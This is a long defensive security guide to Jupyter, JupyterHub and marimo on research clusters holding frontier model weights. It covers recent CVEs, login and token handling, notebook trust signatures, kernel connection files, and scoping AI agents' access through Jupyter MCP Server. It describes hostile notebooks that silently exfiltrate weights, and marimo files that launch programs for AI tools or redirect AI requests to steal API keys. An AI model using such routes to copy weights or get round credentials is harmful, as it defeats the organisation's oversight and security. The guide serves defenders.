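In the first, CVE-2026-40934, Jupyter Server kept the key that signs cookies in a file and didn't replace it when a user changed the password. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-40934* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, cookies issued before the change still worked, even if the user had also restarted the server. An attacker with a stolen cookie kept full access, and the user had no reason to suspect this after doing what security teams normally advise after a theft.

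The flaw affects version 2.17.0 and earlier and is fixed in 2.18.0. OSV describes it only for servers that use passwords, but a team that relies on tokens should test for the same weakness, because the server in Debian's copy of version 2.15.0 accepts a correctly signed cookie without comparing it with the current token. An administrator can test for it in a few minutes by logging in, changing the secret, restarting the server, and reloading the page in the same browser. If the page still opens, the administrator also needs to replace the signing key, which logs everyone out. Restarting the server can unload a researcher's model, so a team that suspects theft may have to choose between keeping the model loaded and being certain that the thief is locked out.

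### An origin check that read only the start of a name

The second flaw concerned requests from other websites. A browser attaches cookies automatically, so a hostile page in one tab could try to use the Jupyter login from another. To prevent this, the server can check the Origin header, which the browser adds to such requests to name the site the page came from, and refuse sites it doesn't recognise. Requests with a token skip this check, because a hostile page would have to know the token to include it.

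An administrator can allow a group of trusted sites by setting `allow_origin_pat` to a pattern. The server checked only whether the start of a site's name matched the pattern. MITRE's *CVE-2026-40110* gives the example of a pattern meant for trusted.example.com that also accepted trusted.example.com.evil.com, which belongs to whoever owns evil.com. If a logged-in researcher visited such a site, it could send requests to the researcher's Jupyter server and, in the worst case, run code there.

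The same flaw has a second number, CVE-2026-6657, so a team that counts open flaws may list it twice. OSV's *CVE-2026-6657* (2026) gives the affected versions as 1.12.0 to 2.17.0, and version 2.18.0 fixes the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6657* rates it moderate, at 6.1 out of 10, because an attack needs a non-default setting and a victim who visits the attacker's site. The US vulnerability database scores it 8.8. On a research cluster, it is useful to check whether anyone has set the pattern. Jupyter ignores the pattern when the administrator has also set `allow_origin`, and a list of exact names is easier to review.

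Updating the operating system may not install the fix. Debian's *CVE-2026-40110* lists the packages in bookworm and trixie as vulnerable. The developers classed the problem as minor and put off or declined a special update. The newer forky and sid had the fixed version, 2.20.0. Researchers also install Jupyter into their own Python environments, so one machine can hold several versions, and the assessor has to check the version each running server uses.

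### Logging in through JupyterHub

JupyterHub replaces the shared secret with a login for each person. It uses OAuth 2, a standard that lets one website confirm a login to another without passing on the password. Organisations usually connect JupyterHub to single sign-on, which lets staff use one account, held by an identity provider, for many services. JupyterHub's documentation describes each step of the login for a user whose browser has no cookies, with GitHub as the identity provider.

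1. The browser requests a notebook from the user's own Jupyter Server. The server finds no credential and redirects the browser to the Hub.
2. The Hub has no record of a login either, so it redirects the browser to the identity provider.
3. The user logs in there and the provider sends the browser back to the Hub with a short-lived code.
4. The Hub contacts the provider directly, exchanges the code for a token, and uses it to look up the user's name. The Hub then sets a cookie that records the login.
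5. The Hub sends the browser back to the user's server with a code of its own.
6. The server exchanges this code for a token from the Hub, and asks the Hub who owns the token. It stores the token, encrypted, in a second cookie.
7. The browser requests the notebook again. The server checks the token with the Hub, confirms that this user may use this server, and opens the page.

The user's Jupyter Server never receives the password or communicates with the identity provider. Each browser has a token that belongs to a named person, so the administrator can revoke one person's access without affecting anyone else's.

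A hardware key strengthens step 3. This is a small device that signs a challenge from the login page, and the signature is valid only for that page's address. An attacker who tricks a researcher into typing a password on a fake page therefore still can't log in as them. The identity provider, not JupyterHub, has to require the key, and an assessor should check that the provider doesn't also accept a weaker method, such as a code sent by text message.

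The identity provider confirms who someone is, but JupyterHub must decide whether to let them in. Before version 5.0, a Hub without a list of permitted users admitted everyone the provider could identify. With a public provider such as GitHub, that meant anyone with an account. JupyterHub's *Changelog* records that 5.0 dropped this default, so a team with an older Hub should check that it has such a list.

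By default, JupyterHub checks whether a user has the `access:servers` permission for a server, and its standard Authorizer then allows that user every action on every resource there. To give a reviewer read-only access to a colleague's server, an administrator has to write a custom Authorizer.

JupyterHub needs its own updates. Its developers released four versions with security fixes between March and August 2026. The latest, 5.5.1, fixes a serious flaw in the feature that lets users share their servers. The flaw doesn't affect Hubs where that feature is off. The developers publish a flaw's details seven days after releasing the fix. Attackers can study the changed code sooner, but a team that updates within the week is probably ahead of most of them.

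### Shorter logins and faster removal

The hardware key protects the login, but a thief who copies the cookie afterwards doesn't need the key. By default, JupyterHub's cookies and the tokens inside them last 14 days. For servers near frontier weights, a team could cut this to one working day, and each researcher would have to touch the key one more time every morning. If a login expires while someone is working, JupyterLab may show an error until they reload the page, but the kernel keeps running.

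When an employee leaves and the organisation closes their account at the identity provider, a short-lived cookie is not enough to end their JupyterHub access quickly. By default, JupyterHub calls a function every five minutes to refresh its information about each active user, but for most login methods that function has traditionally done nothing. OAuthenticator, the add-on that connects JupyterHub to outside providers, has implemented it since version 17.2. According to OAuthenticator's *Refreshing user authentication*, the user must log in again if the provider no longer accepts the stored credentials. The timed check runs only if the administrator has also enabled `auth_state`, where the Hub stores those credentials.

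Each Jupyter Server also caches the Hub's responses for five minutes, so at these defaults a departed employee might have access for around ten minutes after the account closes. Because these checks apply only to new requests, they don't stop a running cell, and an open WebSocket may stay open. The administrator should also stop the person's server when closing the account.

Giving notebook servers permission to read the `auth_state` store is risky because any code in the kernel, including a cell from a hostile notebook, could then act on other company services as the researcher. Researchers like this permission because it lets their code fetch data from those services without another login. On a cluster with access to weights, a better choice is a separate credential for each data source, with only the rights needed for that source.

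### A login check on every route

The marimo terminal flaw came from one address, or route, that lacked a login check. Jupyter Server has a similar weak point in its extensions, which add their own routes.

By default, a route without a login rule is open to anyone who can reach the server. If the administrator sets `allow_unauthenticated_access` to False, the server requires a login on every route not explicitly marked as public, according to Jupyter Server's *Config file and command line options*. Jupyter Server's *jupyter_server.auth package* reserves that mark for pages such as the login form.

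This setting would have helped with the mistake in the GitHub issue *@web.authenticated decorator with IPythonHandler is not working on nbclassic*. The issue reports that an extension author could follow the older notebook software's instructions for requiring a login and still leave a route open, because the newer server did not recognise the older form of the login rule. An author who tested the extension while logged in would not have noticed the problem.

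The setting requires a login but doesn't apply the Authorizer. Jupyter Server consults the Authorizer only on routes whose developer added that check, so a reviewer with read-only access might still be able to run code through an extension. An administrator who relies on read-only accounts should install few extensions on those servers and test each one while logged in as the reviewer.

### Whose identity an AI agent uses

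AI agents now write and run notebook cells too. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. The open-source Jupyter MCP Server uses MCP to give agents access to notebooks and kernels. When an agent asks to run a cell, Jupyter MCP Server passes the code to Jupyter.

Jupyter MCP Server can run on its own or as an extension inside a Jupyter Server. In the basic set-up, the agent has a person's full authority either way. As an extension, the program accepts the same token that the researcher uses. On its own, it requires a separate MCP token from the agent, as its *Authentication* documentation explains, and then uses a stored Jupyter token to reach the kernel. The separate token lets the team revoke the agent's access without disturbing the researcher. But the Jupyter Server receives the same token whether the agent or the researcher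 wrote the cell, so it can't distinguish between them.

If the team gives the program a password instead, ending the agent's session is not enough, because the program logs in again with the stored password when Jupyter refuses a request. The administrator has to change the password or stop the program.

An agent should have its own credential that names both the agent and the person it works for. Jupyter MCP Server's *OAuth 2.1* describes how to arrange this. The organisation's login service asks the user to approve the agent and issues it a token with an expiry time. The MCP program checks who issued the token, whether it has expired, and whether it was meant for this service. It can then identify the user, the agent, and the scopes, which are the kinds of operation the user has allowed, such as `notebooks:read`, `notebooks:write` and `code:execute`.

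The reasoning about the human reviewer also applies to these scopes. An agent that summarises results needs only `notebooks:read`. An agent with `code:execute` can read and change whatever its kernel can, even if it has no other scopes. Scopes also don't restrict which notebooks an agent may open, so the organisation's own software has to check that for each request.

According to Jupyter MCP Server's *Identity*, the program treats a credential with no scopes as having every scope, because an ordinary Jupyter token represents the user directly. The sample code for checking OAuth tokens produces an empty list when a token has no scopes, which would also give that token every scope. A team that uses OAuth should reject such tokens. It should also try to run code with a read-only token and confirm that the program refuses, because a scope has an effect only if the tool checks it.

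Sharing one MCP program among several people can mix up their identities. Its developers tested this by having Alice open a session and Bob send a request through it with his own credential. Over a connection that keeps sessions open, Bob's request ran as Alice. The program avoids this by treating each request separately, but it also stores notebooks and connections in memory that all users share, so the developers advise running one process for each user.

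The instructions for connecting an agent to JupyterHub require a token with the `access:servers` permission. That permission includes running code unless the administrator has written a custom Authorizer, so by default the agent can't be restricted to read-only access. The instructions also re-enable tokens in URLs, which JupyterHub disabled by default in version 5.0. Before re-enabling them, a team should test whether its agent works with the token in the header alone. The team should also set an expiry on the token. Since version 5.1, administrators can cap how long any token lasts.

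The safest option is to give the agent its own JupyterHub account, which comes with a separate server and kernels. The team can then withhold weights from the agent's account while the researcher keeps access. But the agent can't use the model the researcher has already loaded, which is often the reason for wanting an agent in the notebook. If the agent must share the researcher's kernel, the team should assume that the agent can read everything in that kernel's memory, and grant access only for the length of the task.

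## Decide what an opened notebook may do, and what trust signatures leave open

Researchers often open notebooks that other people wrote, such as those that accompany papers or colleagues' half-finished experiments. Before any cell runs, the main danger is in the saved outputs. An output can be an interactive chart in HTML, which can contain JavaScript. If that JavaScript runs in the Jupyter page, it could send code to the researcher's kernels.

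IPython 2.0 introduced the rule that opening a notebook should not run any code. Trust signatures are the part of IPython's security model that deals with saved outputs.

### How a notebook becomes trusted

Jupyter's security model depends on one question, "Did the current user do this?" Jupyter displays outputs from the user's own code in full, with working HTML and JavaScript. For other outputs, it sanitises the HTML by removing the parts that could run code, and ignores the JavaScript. Markdown cells, which hold formatted text, get this stricter treatment whoever wrote them.

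To answer the question for a saved file, the server computes a keyed digest:

signature = HMAC(secret key, notebook contents)

The key belongs to the user and is separate from the key in a kernel's connection file. According to IPython's *Module*, a reference page for an older version, the digest covers the notebook's entire contents. Any change to the code, text or results therefore changes the signature, and nobody without the key can compute the correct signature for an altered file.

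1. When the user runs a notebook and saves it, the server computes the signature and stores it in a database in the user's home directory. The signature stays there when the user sends the notebook to someone else.
2. When the user opens a notebook, the server computes the signature again and looks for it in the database. If it finds a match, Jupyter trusts the saved output. Otherwise the whole file opens as untrusted.
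3. While the notebook is open, Jupyter tracks each output separately. Results from a cell that the user has just run are trusted, while older results beside them may not be.
4. When the user saves again, the server stores a new signature only if no untrusted output remains.

The user can also accept a notebook without running it, through a menu item or a command. Both only compute the signature and add it to the database.

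In the version that IPython's page covers, the software deletes the oldest quarter of the signatures when the signature database reaches its size limit. A notebook that a researcher trusted long ago may therefore open as untrusted even though nobody has changed it, so the untrusted label is weak evidence of tampering.

### One notebook from opening to saving

A researcher receives a notebook from a colleague. It loads a model, computes some statistics and draws an interactive chart. One cell also sends every weight file the researcher can read to an outside machine. The colleague may have written that cell or copied it without reading it.

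1. The researcher opens the notebook. The server finds no matching signature, because the colleague's key and database are different. Jupyter removes the JavaScript from the chart, which may now look broken or blank. Nothing hostile has run.
2. The researcher wants to see the chart and chooses the menu command that runs every cell. Jupyter doesn't check the signature at this point.
3. The hostile cell runs in the kernel with the researcher's full rights and starts sending the weights. It prints nothing, so the page looks normal.
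4. All the results on the page now come from code that the researcher ran, so Jupyter trusts them.
5. The researcher saves the notebook. The server finds no untrusted output and stores a signature for this version.
6. The next morning the notebook opens as trusted, and any JavaScript in its saved results runs immediately.

Jupyter worked as designed at every step. Blocking the chart in step 1 protected the researcher's browser, but it also gave the researcher a reason to run the file. Colleagues can reduce that pressure by saving charts as PNG images, which Jupyter displays even in an untrusted notebook.

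### What the signature leaves out

The signature controls how Jupyter displays saved results and has no effect on which cells the user can run. If a researcher opens a hostile notebook, clears its outputs and saves it, Jupyter marks it as trusted because no untrusted output remains, even if nobody has run or read the code. An auditor therefore can't infer what the code on a cluster does from the fact that every notebook there is trusted.

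The signature also doesn't identify an author or a reviewer. Anyone can use a signer's public key to check who made an ordinary digital signature, but checking an HMAC requires the secret key, which here belongs to the user who made it. The database entry is the same whether the user read every line, ran the cells without reading them or clicked the menu item. If an AI agent runs and saves a notebook under the researcher's account, Jupyter treats the results as the researcher's own.

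Code running in a kernel can also usually forge trust signatures. Only the current user can write to the signature database, but the kernel normally runs as that user, so its code can read the signing key and add signatures. A hostile cell could put JavaScript into the saved outputs of the researcher's other notebooks and sign the altered files. The JavaScript would run whenever the researcher opened one of them, perhaps weeks after the team had stopped the original kernel.

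After an intrusion, the team should replace the signing key as well as the login secrets. The old signatures then stop matching, and each notebook opens as untrusted until its owner reruns or accepts it. A kernel can't read the key if it runs under another account or on a machine without access to the user's home directory. But clusters often make home directories available on every machine, so an administrator has to check whether the kernel's machine has access.

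### When a team shares one signature database

Each person has a different key, so every notebook a colleague sends opens as untrusted. Jupyter's documentation suggests that the recipient rerun the notebook, mark it as trusted, or use a signature database that the whole team shares. A shared database needs one setting, which points everyone's server at the same folder. The team must also share the signing key, because the digest depends on it.

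When a team shares a signature database, a notebook trusted by one member is trusted for all of them. Suppose Alice runs a hostile notebook and saves it, which adds a signature to the shared database. When Bob opens the same file, his server finds the signature, and the JavaScript in the saved results runs in his browser with his login, even though he hasn't run any cells. If he has a model loaded in a kernel, the JavaScript can send that kernel a cell that reads the weights. Any code that runs as one member of the team can also sign files for everyone else.

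For a group that handles frontier weights, the convenience of a shared signature database isn't worth this risk. Saving charts as PNGs avoids much of the inconvenience of going without one, and a colleague who needs the interactive version can read the code and rerun it. Jupyter's documentation suggests using a shared database only through a configuration dedicated to the collaboration. A team that keeps one should follow that advice and use the database only on a server that has no access to weights.

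### Flaws that needed no cell

Protection for saved results also depends on the software that displays them. Several recent flaws let a notebook act with the researcher's access before the researcher ran any of its cells. Most were stored cross-site scripting, in which a script saved in a document runs in another user's browser with that user's access.

MITRE's *HTML injection in Jupyter Notebook and JupyterLab leading to DOM Clobbering* (2024) describes CVE-2024-43805, which an attacker could exploit if a user opened a malicious notebook with Markdown cells. Signatures made no difference, because Jupyter never trusts HTML in Markdown and relies on a sanitiser instead. The sanitiser failed to remove page elements that could take the place of names used by Jupyter's own scripts. The attacker could then read the user's data and send requests as the user. Administrators who couldn't update promptly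 could reduce the risk by turning off Markdown previews and the display of equations, which many research notebooks need.

CVE-2026-42557 involved buttons in documents that can start JupyterLab's internal commands. The sanitiser allowed these buttons in untrusted output, and the component that handled clicks didn't check where a button came from. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2537* (2026), an attacker could make the button look like an ordinary control. A single click could run code in the user's kernels or delete files. The user would see the code run and might stop it, but might not notice the deletion. A related flaw, CVE-2026-40171, let a notebook steal the user's login token with one click, according to *CVE-2026-40171* (2026) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

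Jupyter Server can display a notebook as a plain web page, but a flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-44727, made it unsafe for reading unfamiliar files. The conversion tool doesn't sanitise saved HTML by default, and the server sent the page without the sandbox instruction that tells the browser to keep a page's scripts away from the rest of the site. According to OSV's *Stored XSS in NbconvertFileHandler / NbconvertPostHandler via missing sandbox CSP* (2026), a script in the notebook could therefore use the reader's login and run code in a kernel. For servers that are hard to update, OSV gives a few lines of configuration that add the missing instruction.

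Marimo, the Python notebook whose terminal lacked a login check, had two flaws in the settings that a notebook file can contain. VulnCheck's *marimo < 0.23.15 Code Injection via MCP Server Configuration* describes one of them, CVE-2026-75149. A notebook could name a local program for AI tools to use, and Marimo started that program as soon as someone opened the notebook for editing. A hostile file could therefore run a command on the machine directly, without going through the browser's JavaScript.

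The other marimo flaw let a notebook change the address where marimo sends AI requests. NixOS's *marimo < 0.23.15 API Key Exfiltration via Malicious Notebook PEP-723 Metadata* describes how the notebook's setting overrode the user's own, but marimo still took the user's OpenAI key from the environment. When the user next made an AI request, marimo sent the key to the attacker.

| Flaw | What the user does | Versions affected | Severity out of 10 |
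|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-43805 | Opens a notebook or previews a Markdown file | JupyterLab before 3.6.8 and 4.0.0 to 4.2.4; Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.2.1 | GitHub 7.6; NIST "medium" |
| CVE-2026-42557 | Clicks a button in saved output | JupyterLab before 4.5.7; Notebook 7.0.0 to 7.5.5 | GitHub 8.6; Red Hat 8.8; OSV also lists 9.6 |
| CVE-2026-44727 | Views the notebook as a web page | Jupyter Server before 2.20.0 | GitHub 9.3; Red Hat 9.0; INCIBE also lists 5.4 |
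| CVE-2026-75149 | Opens a notebook for editing | marimo before 0.23.15 | VulnCheck 8.7 |
| Marimo API key theft | Opens a notebook and makes an AI request | marimo before 0.23.15 | 7.1 |

The version of JupyterLab that fixed the one-click flaws also fixed CVE-2026-42266, which isn't triggered by opening a file. Administrators can restrict JupyterLab's extension manager to an approved list of extensions. Corgea's *JupyterLab has an Extension Manager API/GUI Policy Discrepancy* explains that a logged-in user could get past the list by sending the install request directly. The flaw matters most where the administrator has turned off kernels and terminals or moved them to other machines, because an extension runs inside the server. Until they update, administrators can make the extension manager read-only.

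JupyterLab 4.6.2 and 4.5.10 fixed further flaws in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-73415* (2026) describes a crafted SVG, an image file that can contain scripts, which could run code on the server after the user opened it in JupyterLab and then in a new tab. Another flaw involved a settings file that, according to GitLab, another user could plant on a badly protected shared file system. People install JupyterLab Desktop on their own computers, so a scan of a cluster's servers would miss those copies. It also needs a separate update, which Jupyter released after a two-year gap to fix another one-click token leak.

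Corgea's list of JupyterLab flaws goes back to a 2021 case in which the sanitiser failed to clean one attribute of a web form. A sanitiser has to anticipate every way HTML can trigger an action, and developers keep adding features that create new ones. Security teams should expect more such flaws and plan for a researcher opening a hostile file before a fix is available.

### Why the severity scores disagree

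A team that patches everything above a fixed score would handle the conversion flaw very differently depending on whose score it used. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) lists both 9.3 (critical) and 5.4 (medium). These scores come from different versions of the scoring system, but that explains little of the gap, because MITRE's record of the flaw (2026) includes a 9.0 that Red Hat calculated with the same version as the 5.4.

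The scores differ because the scorers expected different amounts of damage. Secualive's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) reproduces the calculation behind 5.4, which assumes limited loss of secrecy, limited tampering and no disruption. Red Hat assumed serious harm in all three. CVEfeed's page on CVE-2024-43805 (2024) shows that NIST and GitHub disagreed about the 2024 flaw for the same reason.

A team with weights on its cluster should use the higher score, because a hostile script in Jupyter can send code to a kernel. Even the description for the 5.4 score includes running code there. The lower scores would suit an ordinary website, where the same script might read one person's account page.

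The severity scores don't measure how often attackers use a flaw. For the 2024 flaw, CVE-2026-42557 and the conversion flaw, the US cybersecurity agency recorded no known exploitation within about a day of publication. Like the decoys' records, this is weak evidence about an attacker who targets one company.

### What Jupyter promised

Jupyter's developers could fairly say that the hostile cell in the colleague's notebook is not their failure. They have never claimed to limit code that a user chooses to run, and a researcher who runs a downloaded Python script gets no more protection. Limits inside Jupyter would also be weak, because they would run in the same process or account as the code they were meant to restrict. The developers do treat it as a vulnerability when a notebook acts as soon as it is opened, and they fixed the Jupyter flaws above for that reason.

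The reply is sound, though the word "trusted" encourages people to think the software checks more than it does. "Show this notebook's saved output in full" would be a more accurate name for the menu item than "Trust Notebook". Requiring notebooks to be trusted before they run near weights would be a mistake, because researchers would comply by clicking the menu item and the organisation would gain no control over the code.

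### Controls for notebooks from elsewhere

The simplest precaution is to read the notebook as plain text before opening it in Jupyter. A text editor shows the code and the saved results without running either. The raw file is tedious to read, so a team can convert it to a Python script, which leaves out the saved results. A script opened in a text editor never reaches the browser, unlike the web page that the conversion flaw affected. The reader should also check commands that install packages, since one short command can bring in far more code than the notebook contains.

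A second person should review the code in notebooks that many people use, and the team should record the approval. The team can store each approved version as a commit in Git, a version-control system, and the author or reviewer can sign the commit with a personal key. Colleagues can then check who signed it and whether the file has changed since. The signature doesn't prove that the code is safe, and hostile code running under the signer's account could sign commits with a key stored on disk. A hardware key that needs a touch for each signature makes this much harder.

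Reviewing every experimental notebook would be impractical, because researchers rewrite cells many times an hour. A team could require review only when a notebook comes from outside, or when someone wants to put it in a shared folder or run it on a machine that can read weights. Reviewers should approve a version without saved results, and the author should then rerun it from the top in a fresh kernel, so that the findings come from the approved code. File review doesn't cover code that a researcher types into a new cell.

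Automatic scanning is easy enough to run on every incoming file, and it works better on saved results than on code. Jupyter labels each saved result by type, so a short program can reject or strip any that contain HTML, SVG or JavaScript. It should also look for HTML in Markdown cells, which carried the 2024 flaw, and for unexpected settings in marimo files. Scanning code for suspicious operations is less dependable, because Python can build and run new code from text that looks harmless. A warning is a good reason to read the notebook, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file from a capable attacker is safe.

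If a researcher needs to run an unfamiliar notebook before anyone has reviewed it, the kernel should have no stored credentials, no access to weights and no way to reach the internet or internal systems. The team should also give it a separate Jupyter Server, because isolating the kernel alone doesn't block attacks through the browser. If the restricted kernel shares the researcher's normal server with a kernel that has a model loaded, a hostile cell can print JavaScript that runs in the page and sends code to that other kernel. Jupyter trusts the output because the researcher ran the cell.

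The separate server needs its own web address and login, and the researcher should use a separate browser profile for it, so that a script running there can't use the login for the main server. The team can delete the environment after each use, including its signature database. Starting the separate server takes longer than opening a file directly, and the researcher can't test the notebook on the real model. A small public model is often enough to show whether the method works. If it does, the researcher can copy the reviewed code into a new notebook and leave the original file and its saved results behind.

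## Separate users and kernels on a shared cluster

A service that accepts connections only from its own machine is private on a laptop, where the person running the notebook is usually the only one with an account. It may not be private on a research cluster, where dozens of people can have accounts and run programs on the same machine.

Users normally connect to a login node, a shared machine where they edit files and submit work as batch jobs. A scheduler then runs each job on a compute node with the processors or GPUs it needs. Home directories are on central storage that every node can reach, so a researcher has the same files on every machine. If a file's permissions are too loose, other users can also read it from any machine.

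*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff at MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre set up their system so that users can't observe or interfere with one another unless they belong to an approved project group. The staff decided that they couldn't solve the problem by making research code safer, because nearly all their users write code, much of it is an untested first version, and new users arrive constantly. The same approach suits notebooks, because Jupyter doesn't try to limit what a cell can do.

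### What the connection file contains

When Jupyter starts a kernel, it writes a connection file and gives the kernel the file's path. The file contains everything another program needs to talk to that kernel.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `transport` | The type of connection, normally `tcp` |
| `ip` | The address the kernel listens on, normally 127.0.0.1 |
| `shell_port`, `iopub_port`, `stdin_port`, `control_port`, `hb_port` | The ports for the kernel's five sockets, which Jupyter chooses at random for each kernel |
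| `signature_scheme` | The method for signing messages, normally `hmac-sha256` |
| `key` | The secret that signs them |
| `curve_publickey`, `curve_secretkey` | Encryption keys, present only when encryption is on |

The connection file can also reveal what a user is working on. *Jupysec*, slides from a talk by Lucas of NVIDIA's red team, shows a real connection file that includes the notebook's full path.

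Some newer kernels receive a registration file instead. It lists one port, which the kernel contacts to report its own connection details. According to Jupyter, this file also contains the signing key, so it needs the same protection.

Jupyter makes the connection file readable only by its owner, but people sometimes write one by hand. For example, the yt Project, which develops simulation analysis software, tells users to create one in the simulation's folder so that they can attach to a kernel inside a running job. Its example uses the compute node's internal network address instead of 127.0.0.1, which opens the kernel's ports to other machines. If the folder is shared, colleagues may also be able to read the key in the file.

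### Attaching to someone else's kernel

Anyone who can read the connection file and reach the ports can send the kernel signed code, which the kernel runs with its owner's rights. If the owner has loaded a model, that code can read the weights from memory. The code goes directly to the kernel, bypassing single sign-on and the Jupyter Server's login and Authorizer.

The owner of a notebook may not notice that someone else has run code in its kernel. In Lucas's demonstration, one cell sets a variable to the name of a trusted storage location, but a later cell displays the name of a hostile one. The only sign in the notebook is that the cell numbers skip from 3 to 5. Even that may be missing, because Jupyter's messaging protocol lets a program run code in the kernel without broadcasting the output or adding to the numbered history.

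If the `key` field in a kernel's connection file is empty, the kernel doesn't check signatures, and anyone who can reach its ports can run code. An administrator should search the cluster for connection files with an empty key.

Even when the file is private and the key is set, other accounts on the node may be able to read the kernel's messages. All accounts on a machine share the address 127.0.0.1, and the operating system normally doesn't check which account is connecting to a port there. The signature stops someone without the key from sending code, but it doesn't encrypt the messages. According to Jupyter's *Transport security for kernels*, any process on the same host that can reach the ports can read messages, including everything the kernel broadcasts. The broadcasts include requests from other users of the kernel as well as results, so an eavesdropper could collect training code,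 loss figures and any password that a cell prints.

*Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (2016) points out that when a scheduler puts several users' jobs on one machine, a firewall at the edge of the cluster doesn't help, because traffic between those jobs never leaves the machine.

### Keeping accounts apart

The first defence is to make home directories private and stop users from accidentally giving others access. At Lincoln Laboratory, the administrator account owns each home directory, so users can't change the top-level permissions on their own. The staff also modified Linux so that ordinary users can't make a file readable by everyone. Support staff can lift this limit with a tool when they publish software, datasets or AI models for all users. On a cluster with frontier weights, the team should tightly restrict that tool, because one mistake with it could let every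 account copy the weights.

By default, Linux also lets each account see other accounts' commands, which can include the path of a connection file or a token typed as an option. Prout and colleagues hide users' processes from one another, along with their jobs in Slurm, a widely used scheduler. Hiding processes also protected their centre from a Slurm flaw, made public in 2020, before anyone there knew about it.

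Unix sockets can replace the kernel's network ports. A Unix socket appears as a file on disk, and the operating system applies ordinary file permissions to it. Jupyter supports these sockets through its `ipc` transport, which uses the port numbers as suffixes in the socket filenames. Researchers should notice no difference, but this works only when the server and the kernel are on the same machine. Linux also has "abstract" Unix sockets, which have no file and so no file permissions. Prout and colleagues list these among the gaps in their own system.

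A scheduler can reserve each compute node for one user. Reserving a node for a single job wastes capacity when a researcher runs many small jobs, so Lincoln Laboratory lets further jobs from the same user fill the node. Users can log in only to nodes where they have a job running. Login nodes still hold many people at once, so they still need the other defences. Reserving nodes by user also doesn't separate one researcher's kernels from each other.

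If several people must share a node, the administrator can give each job its own network namespace, the Linux feature that normally gives a Docker container its own 127.0.0.1. Many research clusters use Apptainer instead of Docker because it doesn't require administrator rights, but its containers typically share the host's network. A notebook in one may look isolated while its ports remain open to everyone on the node.

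Lincoln Laboratory also uses a firewall that checks which account owns the process at each end of a new connection. It allows the connection if the accounts match, or if the connecting user belongs to the listening process's primary group. The firewall covers traffic within a node and between nodes, and it doesn't recheck a connection once it is open. It can miss some traffic on InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, when programs set up connections without TCP.

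Encryption prevents other accounts from reading the kernel's messages. Version 8.9 of Jupyter's client library added it in 2026, but it is off by default. With the setting `auto`, Jupyter encrypts connections to kernels that declare support and starts the others unencrypted, without showing the researcher an error. With `required`, it doesn't start kernels that don't declare support, which makes `required` the better choice near frontier weights. Python's standard kernel supports encryption from version 7.3, though administrators may have to update the file that describes an existing installation. They should install at least version 8.9.1 of the client library, which fixed a problem with restarting encrypted kernels.

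Even with encryption, a kernel's connection file needs restricted permissions. A program connects by presenting the kernel's public key, which Jupyter writes in that file, so anyone who can read the file can connect to the kernel. JupyterHub has an option for encrypting internal traffic, but *Jupyter security map*, a set of working notes on Jupyter's components, points out that it doesn't cover the link between a notebook server and its kernels.

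GPUs don't clear their memory when the scheduler gives them to another user, so a model's weights could remain on the card for the next person to read. Lincoln Laboratory runs the manufacturer's clearing procedure at the end of each job and makes each GPU visible only to the user who has reserved it.

### The folder next door

The operating system, and not only Jupyter, should separate users, because flaws in Jupyter such as CVE-2026-35397 can let one user reach another's files. That flaw let user1 reach the folders of user10 to user19. An administrator can limit a Jupyter Server to one folder, called its root directory. According to Corgea's *Jupyter Server*, the server checked only whether a requested path started with the root directory's name. A server limited to a folder named "test" would also accept a crafted request for a neighbouring folder named "testtest". The origin check that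 accepted the wrong websites failed in a similar way.

An attacker who could choose a one-letter folder name might reach many more folders. The attacker could read, change and delete files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-68* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

The damage depends on which account runs the server. If one account serves everybody's folders, the operating system lets the server open user10's files for user1. If each person's server runs under their own account and home directories are private, the operating system should refuse the request even though Jupyter accepted it.

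Administrators who can't update to version 2.18.0 can rename the folders so that no name begins with another, for example by using names of equal length such as user001 and user010. They should also check neighbouring folders for changed scripts and startup files.

### When two people share a kernel

Colleagues sometimes share a kernel on purpose. Jupyter lets several browsers connect to one kernel, so researchers studying the same large model can load it once and look at the same variables.

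Suppose Alice may read the weights of an unreleased model but not a confidential set of test questions, while Bob may read the questions but not the weights. Alice loads the model in a kernel that runs under her account, then gives Bob access to the kernel.

Bob can now send cells that read the weights, open Alice's other files and use any credentials she has stored. Alice's account can't open the questions, so Bob types his storage password into a cell to fetch them. The questions and the password may stay in the kernel's memory, where Alice can read them, and she could use the password long after the session ends. Nobody approved giving either of them the other's access.

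A week later, the security team learns that a process copied the weight files at 15:10. The operating system recorded Alice's account, because everything in the kernel runs as Alice. Messages to the kernel have a `username` field, but the sender's software fills it in and the kernel doesn't verify it. Even a reliable log of who sent each cell might mislead the team, because Bob could have changed a function that Alice later called. Alice and Bob can also change each other's functions by accident. Jupyter warns that several users' commands on one server may collide and overwrite each other.

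Alice can't safely limit Bob to one kernel either. A contributor to the Jupyter forum discussion *Can we trust user servers?* explains that a person's Jupyter Server runs under the same account as the kernels, so code in a kernel can read the server's memory, including any secrets there.

JupyterHub's *Sharing access to user servers* describes how an administrator can let users share their servers, which is off by default. Users can then grant access to a named person or group, or create an invitation code. Several people can use the same code until it expires, by default after a day, so a colleague who receives one can forward it. Named grants are safer near weights. They require permission to look up other users' names, but exposing names inside one organisation is usually less harmful than a forwarded code. Either method gives access to the whole server, so the team should treat it as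 access to the owner's account.

### Sharing work without sharing access

Alice and Bob can instead share the notebook file and run it in separate kernels under their own accounts. Bob can develop the test on a small public model and send the notebook to Alice, who reads the code before running it on the real model. Neither can run the full test alone, so the people responsible for the weights and the questions have to decide whether to give one of them access to both.

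Simultaneous editing in JupyterLab doesn't provide this separation, because everyone must connect to one server and a kernel that Bob starts there normally runs as the server's owner. Alice and Bob should therefore exchange the file through Git or a project folder. The US supercomputing centre NERSC built a tool for this kind of sharing, which lets users browse a gallery of notebooks, copy one and run it themselves with a kernel that has the right software (Thomas and Cholia, 2021, *Interactive Supercomputing With Jupyter*).

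Separate kernels use more time and hardware because each person loads their own copy of the model. If the model fills several GPUs, a second user can double an already expensive reservation. The two users also can't inspect the same variables.

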